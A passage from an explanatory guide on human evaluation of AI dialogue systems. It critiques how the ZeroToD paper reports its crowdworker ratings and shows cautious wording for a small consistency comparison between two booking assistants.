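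Average scores can shift even when the ranking stays the same. The most fluent program for scientific definitions averaged 3.71 out of 4 in the original study, then 3.12 and 3.02 in two repeats. The booking team therefore shouldn't compare A's average of 2.48 for consistency with an average from another panel, even one that used the same level descriptions.

When two repeats of a study disagree, Belz and colleagues now check which result language-model judges agree with. They stress that the panel behind the other result may have done nothing wrong and just been unusual. Language-model judges can share the same mistakes, so a third human panel would be better evidence.

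### One study, line by line

*Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Mosharrof, Fereidouni and Siddique, 2025) presents ZeroToD, a way to train task-oriented systems without labelling every turn of the training dialogues by hand. Its main question is whether such systems can handle domains, such as hotels or buses, that were not in their training data.

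The main evidence for ZeroToD is an automatic check of its API calls, the researchers' term for tool calls. In unfamiliar domains from one of two dialogue collections, the best version of ZeroToD got 61.07% of the calls completely right, compared with 42.20% for Auto-ToD, an earlier system built on GPT-4o. The researchers supplemented this check with human ratings of informativeness, fluency and task completion on a scale from 1 to 5.

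| Item | What the paper gives | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Three versions of ZeroToD and two earlier systems | – |
| Dialogues | 100 from each collection, half with one domain and half with several | How the researchers chose them, and how many involved unfamiliar domains |
| Raters | Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who did not know which system wrote what | Their number, selection, pay and any exclusions |
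| Assignment | About ten minutes per study session | Ratings per dialogue, and who rated which systems |
| Unit | Dialogues in the main text, single replies in the instructions | Which of the two the raters scored |
| Levels | Descriptions of 1 and 5, with good and bad examples | Descriptions of 2, 3 and 4 |
| Results | A chart and a short summary | A table of averages, raw scores, agreement and significance tests |

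A reader can roughly estimate the number of rating sessions, but not the number of raters. If all five systems handled all 200 dialogues, there were 1,000 versions to rate. At one minute each, a ten-minute session would cover ten versions, so rating every version once would take 100 sessions. One worker could have done many sessions, so there might have been a handful of raters or hundreds.

A bigger problem is that the paper defines task completion in two ways. In the main text, it means whether a system makes accurate API calls. The raters were instructed to judge whether a reply "successfully progresses or completes the task", with no mention of API calls. In their example of good task completion, the system has found a table and asks whether to reserve it, but hasn't booked anything yet.

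In a sample dialogue from the paper, Auto-ToD sends a search command when it should reserve a table, then tells the user that the reservation has been made. A rater who saw only the conversation could reasonably give that reply a 5. The paper doesn't make clear whether raters also saw the commands.

The study does several things well. The researchers publish their instructions, hide the systems' names and use more dialogues than many studies do. They also check API calls separately and break the results down by type of error, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the ratings.

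The claim that the ratings confirm the paper's other findings goes too far. The ratings show only that, on these 200 dialogues, crowdworkers scored the two larger versions of ZeroToD above the other three systems for fluency and for apparent progress with the task. Readers can't tell how likely other raters would be to agree, or how the systems compare in unfamiliar domains. With a file of scores that gave each worker an anonymous number, readers could answer many of the open questions.

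### Wording the booking result

The booking team could easily make a similar mistake with A's lead in consistency. This sentence claims too much:

> Human evaluation confirms that assistant A is significantly more consistent than assistant B, so guests can rely on what it tells them.

It hides the size of the panel and calls a difference significant that could be due to chance. It also makes a promise to guests, although none of them rated consistency and A received more of the lowest scores than B. Three raters can support this:

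> Three trained outside raters scored assistants A and B for consistency on the same 50 booking goals, using a scale of 1 to 3. A averaged 0.14 points higher than B (95% interval for these raters −0.07 to 0.35), with differences by rater of +0.24, +0.20 and −0.02. But the raters also gave A more 1s, the lowest score (16% against 6%), so the study does not establish which assistant is more consistent.
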